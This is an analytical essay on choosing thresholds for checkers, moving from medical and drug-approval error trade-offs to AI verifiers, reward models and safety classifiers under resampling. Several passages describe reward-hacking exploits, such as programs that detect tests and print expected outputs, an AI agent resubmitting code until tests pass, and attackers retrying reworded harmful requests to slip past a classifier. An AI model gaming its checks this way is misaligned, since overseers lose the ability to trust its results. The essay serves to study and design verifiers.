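Randolph Nesse's smoke detector principle is a well-known argument from evolutionary medicine for lopsided thresholds. People tolerate an alarm that goes off for burnt toast because a missed fire would be far worse. The formal version in Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, concerns all-or-none defenses such as vomiting and panic, which the body should trigger whenever they do less harm than the expected harm they prevent.

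Suppose that an untreated poisoning is 100 times as harmful as vomiting, and that vomiting always removes the poison. The body should then respond to any chance of poison above 1%. At that threshold, 99 alarms in 100 are false. Nesse concludes in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that such false alarms are normal and optimal, however distressing. Error management theory, a related idea in evolutionary psychology, extends the argument from bodily defenses to judgments. It predicts that natural selection will favor the less harmful kind of mistake.

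This is a calculation more than a body of evidence. It proves that a well-designed alarm can be wrong most of the time, but being wrong that often doesn't show that an alarm is well designed. The result also depends on the defense doing little harm. If vomiting did 20 units of harm, the threshold would be 20%.

Critics have raised two objections to the idea. Matar, Heeren and colleagues object that psychologists often call anxiety adaptive without a framework that defines its function or separates useful anxiety from harmful anxiety. They propose using signal detection theory more carefully. Pete Trimmer's objection is more fundamental. According to the news report *Live fast die young* (2017), he found in his models that in many cases prey should become less wary as predators become more common, which is the opposite of what the standard theory predicts. The standard calculation treats each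 alarm as a separate decision, but if the danger is always there, an animal that hides every time goes hungry, and a shorter expected life leaves it less future to protect. A classifier that repeatedly blocks the same user raises a similar problem, since the tenth refusal may do more damage than the first.

An animal that responds to a 1% risk has already accounted for one error being worse than the other, so that difference is not a reason to overestimate the risk as well. If the animal also mistook a 0.1% risk for a 1% risk, it would respond too often even by Nesse's rule.

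### When caution costs more than it saves

Drug regulators also choose between two errors, approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one. US trials usually allow an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the chance that would minimize expected harm to patients for individual diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, it was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so 2.5% was too lenient.

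*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), the working paper behind this study, bases the harm of each error on severity scores. It uses US statistics on deaths and disability to rate each disease from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The adverse effects of medical treatment score 0.07, which the paper uses as the harm of taking an ineffective drug. Rejecting an effective drug for pancreatic cancer is about ten times as bad as approving an ineffective one, while for prostate cancer approving an ineffective drug is 1.4 times as bad as rejecting an effective one. The optimum also accounts for harm to patients during the trial and the delay from a longer trial.

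The 2.5% standard was stricter than the optimum for 20 of the 25 diseases in the working paper and more lenient for the other five, which included diabetes and breast cancer. The standard would be optimal for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 to 0.04 that affects about 15,000 to 25,000 people.

The direction of the result for pancreatic cancer is convincing, because a dying patient without other treatments has little to lose. The exact figure is much less certain, because the working paper assumes that half of the drugs on trial work. If 60% did, the optimal rate for pancreatic cancer would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. Regulators would need good evidence about how often such drugs work before relying on the method. According to *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on Bayesian trials treats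 such prior probabilities as pre-study information, not as subjective belief. The working paper also assumes that side effects are equally harmful for every drug and that a lower approval standard would not attract weaker drugs.

Even a low false-alarm rate can affect most people when a test is repeated, as in cancer screening. If each round of screening gives 10% of healthy people a false alarm, and the rounds are independent, 65% of them will have at least one in ten rounds. Follow-up tests then do harm of their own, and in the prostate study about three-quarters of the biopsies found no cancer (192 of the 740 men had it). By the same arithmetic, if a classifier blocks 1% of harmless requests, a user who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one refusal.

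Overdiagnosis, finding a real disease that would never have hurt the patient, is harder to see because the test is right. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg put low-grade prostate cancer in this category because early treatment benefits only patients with high-grade cancer. In a table of errors, finding a low-grade tumor would count as a success, even though the patient gets a biopsy and perhaps treatment without benefit.

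A safety classifier can have the same problem if its labels mark a whole topic as harmful. Refusing a question whose answer is in any textbook then counts as a correct rejection. Changing the cost ratio is a poor remedy, because it also changes how the classifier handles dangerous requests. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg avoid the problem in their example by making high-grade cancer the target of the test. Developers can do the same for a classifier by relabeling the data so that a request counts as harmful only if answering it would add to the danger.

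### Should the required evidence depend on the stakes?

Philosophers of science discuss this question as inductive risk. Kaivanto and Steel credit the classic argument to Richard Rudner in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

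Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. In AI, the team that builds a classifier would supply calibrated probabilities, and whoever deploys it would choose the threshold.

One reply draws on later work by Heather Douglas, who pointed out that people judge which error is worse before they have a probability to report. For example, someone has to decide whether a borderline tissue sample counts as malignant and which statistical model to use. People who label training data for a safety classifier face a similar choice with ambiguous requests. If they mark doubtful cases as harmful to be on the safe side, the classifier will tend to give such requests a higher probability of harm. A deployer who then picks a strict threshold for the same reason applies that caution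 twice.

Jeffrey's division of labor still suits reward models and classifiers, because it lets deployers with different cost ratios use the same scores. Douglas's point is a reason to give labelers a written, neutral rule for doubtful cases. Approving an output is a practical act, so there is little force here in Isaac Levi's classic objection that only scientific values such as simplicity should decide what scientists accept.

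### What drives each cost

For reward models and safety classifiers, five questions account for much of the difference between a low cost ratio and a high one.

| | A false approval costs more if | A false rejection costs more if |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | the output deletes data or reveals dangerous instructions | the user needs an answer at once, as in an emergency |
| Is there a later check? | the output takes effect without review | nobody reviews refusals and users can't appeal |
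| How many people share the error? | one bad output can harm many people | the same rule blocks a whole profession |
| Does training copy it? | the model learns to produce more outputs like it | the model loses its only example of a good solution |
| What else could the user do? | the harmful information is hard to find elsewhere | no other tool or person can help |

Later checks can change the ratio R by a factor of several. Suppose a verifier approves code written by an AI system, and a human reviewer then catches 80% of the bad code that gets through. Each catch takes an hour of work, and each miss takes 20 hours. The average false approval therefore adds 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20, or 4.8 hours. If a false rejection adds half an hour to generate and test another attempt, R is 9.6. Without the reviewer, every false approval adds 20 hours, so R is 40. At a base rate of 50%, removing the reviewer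 moves the choice from the lenient point to the strict one.

The number of people affected matters only if it differs between the two errors. In the drug-approval model, the harm from each error grows in proportion to the number of patients, so their ratio stays the same, and the optimal error rate hardly changes once a disease affects more than 200,000 people. For a safety classifier, the number matters when a refusal affects one user but a harmful answer could affect thousands of strangers.

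The two errors also have unequal effects when approved answers become training data. In rejection sampling, wrongly rejecting one good answer does little harm if other good ones remain. But when a hard prompt has only one correct answer among the candidates, rejecting it removes everything the model could have learned from that prompt.

A false rejection does less harm when the user has good alternatives, just as rejecting an effective drug does less harm when other treatments exist. Montazerhodjat and Lo's severity scores take existing treatments into account, and they attribute the low score for prostate cancer and the high score of 0.49 for cirrhosis of the liver to the difference in available treatments. Anthropic passes blocked biology requests to a weaker model, so the user still gets an answer. Each false rejection therefore does less harm than an outright refusal would, which justifies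 a somewhat stricter threshold.

The estimate also depends on whose losses are counted. Kaivanto and Steel ask whether a medical threshold reflects the interests of the patient, the doctor, the hospital, the insurer or the national health system. One widely reported harmful answer may hurt an AI developer far more than a million small refusals. Or the developer may lose customers through refusals while outsiders bear the harm from harmful answers. In either case, the ratio that suits the developer can differ greatly from the one that suits everyone affected.

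### Where the comparison with medicine fails

The medical methods give a reliable answer only for items that don't adapt to the checker. A tumor doesn't change its appearance when a hospital moves its cutoff, but attackers and models in training do adapt. Adaptation can also increase the harm from an error. A missed tumor harms one patient, but a harmful request that gets through also shows the sender, and anyone the sender tells, what to try next.

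Airport security is a closer comparison in this respect. Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, looked for the best cutoff for giving low-risk passengers a quicker check, and learned that the US Transportation Security Administration doesn't use a fixed one. It selects passengers partly at random, giving those who appear safer a higher chance, so that an attacker can't count on the quick check. If nobody adapts, this produces worse errors overall than the best fixed cutoff, so the agency is accepting worse errors in exchange for deterrence.

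Randomness deters someone who has one attempt and faces arrest if it fails, but it offers much less protection when a sender can retry a failed request a minute later without penalty.

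## How choosing among many candidates changes the right threshold

Developers, like attackers, can benefit from retries. If a verifier rejects an answer, the system can generate another. Under the cost rule for a single output, a rejection is final, so a false rejection loses a good output. When the system can retry, a false rejection mainly means generating more answers, so a stricter threshold is often worthwhile.

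### Drawing until one answer passes

Suppose a system generates answers to one prompt, one at a time, and delivers the first that the verifier approves. Let p be the base rate, here the share of the generator's answers to this prompt that are good. Each draw produces an approved good answer with probability p × TAR and an approved bad one with probability (1 − p) × FAR. The search ends when either happens, so if the draws are independent:

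average draws = 1 / (p × TAR + (1 − p) × FAR)

The delivered answer is a random approved one, so its chance of being good is the precision at that threshold.

At a base rate of 10%, the lenient point approves 13.5% of draws, so it takes 7.4 draws on average to get an answer, and that answer is good 67% of the time. The strict point approves 4.45% of draws, so it takes 22.5 draws, and the answer is good 90% of the time. The 15.1 extra draws cut the chance of a wrong answer by 23.2 percentage points. Dividing 15.1 by 0.232 gives 65, so the strict point is cheaper once a wrong answer costs more than about 65 draws, or 65 cents at one cent per draw. A bug that takes a programmer ten minutes to find costs far more than that. The break-even is about 70 draws at a base rate of 50% and about 320 at 1%, where the strict point needs 112 draws per answer.

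The earlier cost rule applies here with a different cost for rejection. Let W be the cost of a wrong answer and V the expected total cost of starting the search again, both measured in draws. If an answer has probability q of being good, approving it costs (1 − q) × W on average and rejecting it costs V. The system should approve when q is above 1 − V/W, which corresponds to a cost ratio of (W − V)/V. When W is 65, V is about 29 at both the strict and lenient points, so the ratio is 1.2. At a 10% base rate, this is also the ratio at which the strict point overtook the lenient one for single outputs.

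This ratio never exceeds 8.9 at the strict point, however harmful a wrong answer is, because starting again also risks a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is as bad as 1,000 draws, a search at the strict point has a total loss equivalent to about 124 draws. A system that may return nothing should therefore start the search only if leaving the user without an answer is worse than that.

Some searches run much longer than the average. About 5% take more than 20 draws at the lenient threshold and more than 65 at the strict one, so real systems usually limit the number of draws.

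### The ceiling that false approvals set

More draws make it more likely that something passes, but they don't make an approved answer more likely to be good. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves a formula for a system that generates N candidates and submits a random approved one, or nothing if none passes. With s as the share of draws that the verifier approves:

chance of submitting a good answer = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

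For the running example at a base rate of 10%, this gives:

| Candidates | Lenient point | Strict point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 34.4% | 18.3% |
| 10 | 51.0% | 32.9% |
| 30 | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 66.7% | 88.9% |
| No limit | 66.7% | 89.9% |

The lenient point is better for up to 28 candidates, and the strict point is better for 29 or more. By 29 candidates, the lenient point has almost reached its ceiling.

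The same pattern appears on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for AI agents to fix. A language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With one attempt per issue, rejecting patches rated below 0.5 lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt. SPLIT, the planning method in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

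Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, state the contrast between the two errors as a theorem. (A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not only the final answer.) The theorem covers best-of-N selection with a checker that returns only 1 or 0. It assumes that the N answers are independent, that N is large and that the share of answers approved doesn't shrink towards zero. It has two parts:

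- If the checker approves every good answer but also some bad ones, the chance of selecting a good answer approaches p / (p + (1 − p) × FAR), which is below 1. A higher FAR lowers this ceiling.
- If the checker never approves a bad answer and approves at least some good ones, the chance approaches 1. False rejections only slow the approach.

Each part assumes the other error is zero, but real checkers make both. In Agrawal and colleagues' general formula, the ceiling depends on FAR divided by TAR, so false rejections also lower it whenever the FAR is above zero. At a base rate of 10% and a FAR of 5%, the ceiling is 69% if the checker approves every good answer, 67% if it approves 90% of them and 50% if it approves 45%. Halving the TAR lowers the ceiling as much as doubling the FAR. Raising a threshold therefore lifts the ceiling only if it cuts the FAR by a larger factor than the TAR. Moving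 from the lenient to the strict point lifts it because the FAR falls tenfold and the TAR by a factor of only 2.25.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a process reward model with PRISM, a method that teaches the model to rank correct steps above plausible wrong ones. On a test of individual steps, false approvals fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while false rejections rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The ratio of FAR to TAR fell from about 0.73 to 0.54, and the new model chose better final answers from sets of candidates. This supports giving priority to reducing false approvals, but it doesn't test the theorem directly, because the experiments added up the scores of all candidates with the same answer, whereas the theorem is about picking one candidate.

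Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict can also move the ceiling in either direction. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that majority voting raises the ceiling only if it multiplies the TAR by more than the FAR. In a test with eight language-model judges on the MATH-500 problems, going from one call to nine raised the approval rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so asking more of them mostly repeated the same mistake. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the approval of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidates per question, raised success by 4.8 points.

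### Prompts that the generator can't solve

The base rate differs from prompt to prompt. On a prompt that the generator never gets right, every approved answer is wrong, so drawing until one passes guarantees a false approval. The false approval comes after an average of 20 draws at the lenient point and 200 at the strict one. Limiting the number of draws therefore helps prevent false approvals and also saves money.

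In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were really correct. Each model wrote 200 programs per task. A correct submission earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a fixed number of points, and submitting nothing earned zero. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though generating more programs lost no points. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts.

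The best limit was two or five attempts because some tasks were easy and others were hard. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where an approved program was more likely to be wrong. A single base rate can't explain such a limit, because on one prompt with a fixed precision, each approved answer is worth the same on average, and more attempts either always help or always hurt.

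A small calculation reproduces this. Suppose the generator is right 50% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, and a wrong answer again loses 4 points. The lenient point's precision is 95% on the easy prompts and 15% on the hard ones. Its average score is 0.081 points per prompt with one attempt and 0.083 with two, but −0.36 with ten. At the strict point, the best limit is 12 attempts, for an average of 0.35. A stricter threshold thus allows more attempts and earns more from them. (The example holds TAR and FAR constant, although in practice both shift with the prompt and the generator.)

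The ceiling also limits how much resampling can help a cheap, weak model. If a strong model's first answer is right more often than the weak model's approved answers, the weak model can't catch up by resampling. In Stroebl and colleagues' tests, several models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, even with unlimited attempts.

Averaging over prompts also makes resampling look better than it is. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a small Llama model solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Entering the average base rate into the draws formula produces the same overestimate, so estimating the base rate separately for easy and hard prompts is safer.

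### What the corner of the ROC curve decides

Raising the threshold moves the operating point toward the bottom-left corner of the ROC curve, where the verifier approves almost nothing. Near that corner, TAR divided by FAR is the slope of the curve. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that this slope sets the limit for a single prompt, both for drawing until one answer passes (which they call rejection sampling) and for best-of-N:

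limit = p × slope / (p × slope + 1 − p)

At a base rate of 10%, a slope of 80 gives a limit of 90%, and a slope of 891 gives a limit of 99%. If some good answers score higher than any bad answer, the curve starts above the corner and the limit is 100%.

Rejection sampling and best-of-N approach the same limit in accuracy, but rejection sampling gets close with fewer draws. Dorner and colleagues prove that, at the same average number of draws, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N if the ROC curve is concave. A concave curve's slope never increases from left to right, which means that a higher score is never weaker evidence of quality.

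With a perfect verifier and a base rate of 50%, best-of-two is right 75% of the time, because it fails only when both answers are bad. Drawing until one passes also takes two draws on average, but it is always right. Best-of-two does worse because it draws a second answer even when the first was good, and stops after the second even when both were bad.

The running example shows a similar gap. Suppose the verifier gives only three scores. Candidates approved at the strict point get the top score, those approved only at the lenient point get the middle score, and the rest get the lowest. Best-of-N picks at random among the candidates that share the highest score. Its accuracy is the sum, over the three scores, of the chance that the score is the highest in the batch times the precision at that score.

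| Method, at a 10% base rate | Draws | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Until one passes, lenient point | 7.4 on average | 67% |
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 49% |
| Until one passes, strict point | 22.5 on average | 90% |
| Best-of-23 | 23 | 76% |

Best-of-N still has practical advantages. It uses a known number of draws, and the system can make them all at once.

In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) add a limit on how far the delivered answers may depart from what the generator would normally produce. They measure this departure by how many times more likely the system is to deliver an answer than the generator is to write it, averaged over the delivered answers. When the system delivers the first approved answer, this equals the average number of draws, so a limit of 10 would allow the lenient point but not the strict one. To stay within such a limit,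 they propose sometimes accepting an answer the verifier rejected. They conclude that these rejection methods suit tight limits, while best-of-N suits loose ones.

#### Why small trials mislead

Using the verifier to choose between two candidates, instead of taking one, raises accuracy by p × (1 − p) × (2 × AUC − 1), where p is the chance that a single candidate is correct. Verifiers with the same AUC therefore do equally well with two candidates. With thousands of candidates, only the slope of the ROC curve at the origin matters, and that region contributes almost nothing to the AUC. Dorner and colleagues prove that results up to any fixed number of candidates are compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy can't fall as the number of candidates grows, but it may stop improving immediately or rise to 100%.

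They tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on MATH-500. Models from the Qwen3 and Llama families wrote the answers and scored them from 0 to 10. For a few individual questions, they sampled and scored 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curve and used it to predict the accuracy of both methods. The predictions closely matched the simulated results. This confirms the formulas but is weaker evidence that they can forecast accuracy on new answers, because the same 1,000 answers supplied both the curve and the simulated results.

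On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to three candidates and then diverged. Across the full GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter verifier likewise matched a 32-billion-parameter one at small budgets and fell behind at larger ones. On both full test sets, rejection sampling beat best-of-N for the same average number of draws, even though the researchers stopped each search after 25 draws and counted unfinished searches as wrong. The gap closed as the average number of draws grew. The theorems cover only single prompts, so these results are useful evidence that rejection sampling's advantage also holds on average across many prompts.

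Measuring the verifier's errors directly gives better forecasts than extending a trend, at least for approve-or-reject checks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used 32 answers per problem to forecast success with up to 8,192, for a simulated verifier with known error rates. Extending the trend missed by 7.6 points on average, while the formula based on error rates missed by 1.9. For choosing the top-scoring patch on SWE-bench, extending the trend did better, with an average error of 1.6 points against 3.3 for the formula for that case, which depends on the very highest scores, where a small trial has little data.

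### When a stricter threshold backfires

Precision can fall as the threshold rises. This happens mildly with the bell curves fitted to the running example, in which the scores of bad outputs spread more widely than those of good ones. At a base rate of 10%, precision peaks at about 95% when the threshold is high enough that each approval takes about 420 draws on average. When the threshold is so high that each approval takes 270,000 draws, precision falls to 85%.

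Exploits can make precision fall much sooner. An exploit is a bad output that the verifier reliably approves and an optimizer can find and repeat, such as a program that detects the tests and prints the expected results. Suppose half of all outputs are good, and their scores follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Scores of ordinary bad outputs have mean 0 and the same standard deviation. One bad output in 1,000 is an exploit, and exploit scores have mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5.

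| Threshold | TAR | FAR | Average draws | Precision | Precision without exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.4% | 3.8 | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.23% | 12 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.10% | 84 | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.13% | 0.05% | 1,081 | 73% | 99.98% |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 cuts the TAR by a factor of more than 100 but the FAR by a factor of less than 5, because almost all exploits score above 4. The developer then needs nearly 90 times as many draws and gets about 18 times as many wrong answers. Someone who watched only the FAR would still think each change was an improvement, because the FAR falls at every step.

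The problem is hard to see in standard evaluations. The exploits lower the AUC only from 0.921 to 0.920, and a test set of 1,000 bad outputs has a 37% chance of containing no exploits. In this example, a very high score is a reason for suspicion, so approving only outputs that score between 3 and 4 would give a precision of 99.0%, higher than any single cutoff. That advantage would last only until the generator found an exploit that scored in that range.

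Best-of-N has no threshold, but adding candidates has the same effect as raising one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that as the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of choosing the top-scoring one converges to the precision at the top of the score range. Many scores have a maximum. If the verifier in the example gave the same maximum score to everything at 5 or above, best-of-N would converge to 73% accuracy, and 5,000 candidates would have a 99% chance of including at least one with that score. If scores had no maximum, precision would recover above about 6 because the exploits' scores are tightly bunched, but reaching such scores would take tens of thousands of candidates.

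Dorner and colleagues show that when answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N can get worse with more candidates only if the ROC curve is not concave, and the exploits make it non-concave.

The highest scores are more reliable on some tasks than on others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score, which combines many weaker verifiers, was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, worse than a single call to one judge. On SWE-bench, taking the top-scoring patch beat every fixed threshold tested when there were at least two attempts. The threshold systems in that test generated a fixed number of patches and submitted a random approved one, so the result doesn't contradict the advantage of rejection sampling.

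Weighted majority voting relies less on any single score than picking the top-scoring candidate does. It adds up the scores of all candidates that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that, with 128 candidates per problem, picking the single top-scoring solution was more than 10 points less accurate than weighted voting, averaged across tasks.

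*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) shows that plain voting also has a ceiling when questions have several correct answers. Suppose 60% of candidates are correct but split evenly among four different answers, while the other 40% all give the same wrong one. The wrong answer gets 40% of the votes and each correct one gets 15%, so adding candidates makes voting more certain to choose the wrong answer. On cause-and-effect questions with several correct answers, a rule-based checker chose a valid answer 42.1% of the time, while voting, a reward model and a language-model judge each did so about 30% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the checker because the test was graded using the same rule.

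### Repeated attempts on a gate

A safety classifier faces the same arithmetic when someone keeps sending harmful requests. Every submission is bad, so only the FAR matters:

chance of at least one approval in N tries = 1 − (1 − FAR)^N

At a FAR of 0.1%, 1,000 independent tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong approval. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a FAR of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. An attacker needs 14 tries for a 50% chance of success at the lenient threshold and 139 at the strict one, about ten times as many. An AI agent that resubmits its code until the tests pass creates the same risk on any task it can't solve.

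Real tries are not independent. If the classifier always gives the same text the same score, resending an identical request achieves nothing, and small rewordings may fail for the same reason the original did. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula implies. Since attackers can reuse a wording that worked, the cost of a false approval has to include every later use of that wording.

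Limiting the number of refusals per account can help more than a stricter threshold. Suppose an operator suspends an account after ten refusals. At a FAR of 0.1%, an attacker has about a 1% chance of getting a harmful request approved before suspension. A user who sends 100 harmless requests, each with a 1% chance of refusal, has less than a one in ten million chance of being refused ten times. These figures assume that errors are independent. A biologist whose ordinary questions all resemble dangerous ones could reach the limit in a morning. An attacker could also avoid the limit by using many accounts.

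## Why an ROC curve misleads when candidates are chosen to pass

An ROC curve describes how a checker scored one particular set of good and bad outputs. The calculations so far assume that the same curve holds for the outputs the checker will score in use. Selection pressure (searching, filtering or training for a high score) tends to break that assumption, and the AUC, the usual one-number summary of the curve, does not show this problem.

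### AUC averages over thresholds nobody would use

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) points out that the AUC equals the average TAR over all FARs, weighted equally. FARs up to 1% therefore get only 1% of the weight, even though a developer who fears false approvals may use only that part of the curve. As a result, one checker can have a higher AUC than another and still be worse at every threshold the developer would consider.

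Suppose two checkers have bell-shaped scores. Checker A is the one from the earlier examples, with a d′ of 2. Checker B's scores for good candidates spread twice as widely as its scores for bad ones, and average 2.5 of the bad scores' standard deviations higher.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.868 |
| TAR at a FAR of 0.1% | 14% | 38% |
| TAR at a FAR of 0.5% | 28% | 48% |
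| TAR at a FAR of 20% | 88% | 80% |
| Lowest cost per 1,000 outputs (50% base rate, cost ratio 1) | 159 | 186 |
| Lowest cost per 1,000 outputs (10% base rate, cost ratio 10) | 95 | 70 |

The two curves cross at a FAR of 6.7%. Checker A is better when both kinds of error are equally harmful and half the outputs are good. When good outputs are rare and false approvals are especially harmful, Checker B's errors do about a quarter less total harm, despite its lower AUC. The difference can matter even more when a system draws many candidates. Dorner and colleagues plot two artificial verifiers to show this. One improves much faster at first but then stalls, and the other overtakes it because its ROC curve is steeper at the origin.

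ROC curves often cross. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets in which only one dataset had a classifier that was best along the whole curve. Developers often compare a checker with a slightly modified version of itself, and curves that are close together are especially likely to cross.

Hand's main criticism is that AUC weights cost ratios differently for different checkers. For each cost ratio, some threshold gives the lowest cost. A developer who doesn't know the cost ratio could average these lowest costs over the plausible ratios. Hand proves that ranking checkers by AUC amounts to doing this, with each threshold weighted in proportion to how many outputs, good and bad together, score there. The weight on a given cost ratio therefore depends on how a checker spreads its scores, even though how bad a false approval is depends on the application, not the checker. Hand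 compares using AUC to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

The weights can also be very different from any a developer would choose. For Checker A, on data with a base rate of 10%, only about 6% of the weight falls on cost ratios above 1, where a false approval is worse than a false rejection. About 45% falls on ratios at which a false rejection is more than 66 times as bad as a false approval.

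In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) reply that the inconsistency arises only if people always choose the best threshold. They suppose instead that a user picks an item at random and uses its score as the threshold, with every relative weighting of the two error rates equally likely. The expected loss is then (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4, so a higher AUC always means a lower loss, and the error rates are weighted the same way for every checker. They add that assuming optimal thresholds is too optimistic, because the best threshold on test data may not be the best in use.

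The reply is mathematically sound, but it doesn't help someone who is choosing a threshold with care. Under this formula even a perfect checker has an expected loss of 1/4, because the random threshold wastes its ability. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, accept that AUC is a valid measure of how well a score separates two classes. They object to using it to judge decisions, since items rarely arrive in pairs with one known to be good and the other bad. (Best-of-two selection is a partial exception, because its accuracy depends only on the AUC and the base rate.)

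Three alternatives put the weight where the developer needs it:

- **Partial AUC** averages the TAR over a limited range of FARs. For FARs up to 1%, the average is 26% for Checker A and 47% for Checker B, which reverses the ranking by full AUC. The developer has to choose the range before looking at the results.
- **The H-measure**, Hand's own proposal, averages the lowest cost over one distribution of cost ratios for all checkers. It reports how far a checker reduces that cost compared with one that can't separate the classes at all. The default distribution in the 2021 paper is a poor fit for most answer verifiers. At a base rate of 10%, it peaks where a false rejection is nine times as bad as a false approval, which is the same ratio that Youden's J implies. A developer should supply a distribution instead.
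- **A cost curve**, which Flach and colleagues prefer, plots the lowest loss against the relative weight of the two errors. Like a net benefit curve, it shows which checker is better over the plausible range.

All three depend on how accurately the developer has measured the curve in that range. *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers* (2019) reports that the measured curves of machine-learning classifiers commonly dip below the diagonal near one end. A dip at the bottom left means the highest scores go to bad outputs more often than chance would predict. A smooth curve fitted to the whole dataset can hide the dip.

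### A new mix of outputs can mean a new curve

Webb and Ting (2005) argue in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance* that an ROC curve often changes when the base rate does. They say this happens if a class contains subclasses that become more or less common at different rates, or if the measured attributes cause the class. Advocates of ROC analysis value the curve because they expect it to stay the same, so that if good outputs become rarer, a developer can recalculate β and move along the same curve.

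Their example is a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and the diary is free. Suppose the weather and the diary are independent, and a model ignores the diary and predicts a game on every pleasant day. It predicts every game that is played, so its TAR is always 100%.

| Pleasant days | Free days | Base rate of playing | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 9% |
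| 90% | 50% | 45% | 82% |

The base rate rises from 25% to 45% whether the golfer retires or the climate improves, but the FAR falls in one case and more than doubles in the other. You therefore can't predict the new error rates from the new base rate alone.

Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, answer that causation often runs the other way, as when an infection causes fever and coughing. During an epidemic more people are infected, but the infection causes the same symptoms, so the curve still holds. They also cite a factory heater that fails more often as it ages but produces the same kind of defect each time. They concede an important exception in phone fraud, where both honest customers and fraudsters fall into subgroups that behave differently. If one subgroup grows faster than the others, both error rates can change.

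That exception is normal for verifiers. Wrong answers include arithmetic slips, misread questions, plausible but false arguments and exploits, and a verifier catches some more easily than others. Good outputs also vary. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that reason before giving a verdict. The models tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so on hard problems they often rejected a correct answer because their own was wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the false rejection rate in these tests was 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. A harder set of prompts thus lowers both the base rate and the TAR.

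Medical writers came to call this problem spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in 1978 that a test can look better than it is if the study includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. They blamed this, and a failure to keep test readings independent of the diagnosis, for early enthusiasm about the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, both of which later disappointed doctors.

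A common cause is recruiting sick and healthy people separately. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course text, warns that such studies tend to include people whose condition is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice. Researchers may create a similar problem when they make wrong answers by corrupting right ones, as in the tests of AceMath-7B-RM, because a real generator's mistakes may be harder to catch.

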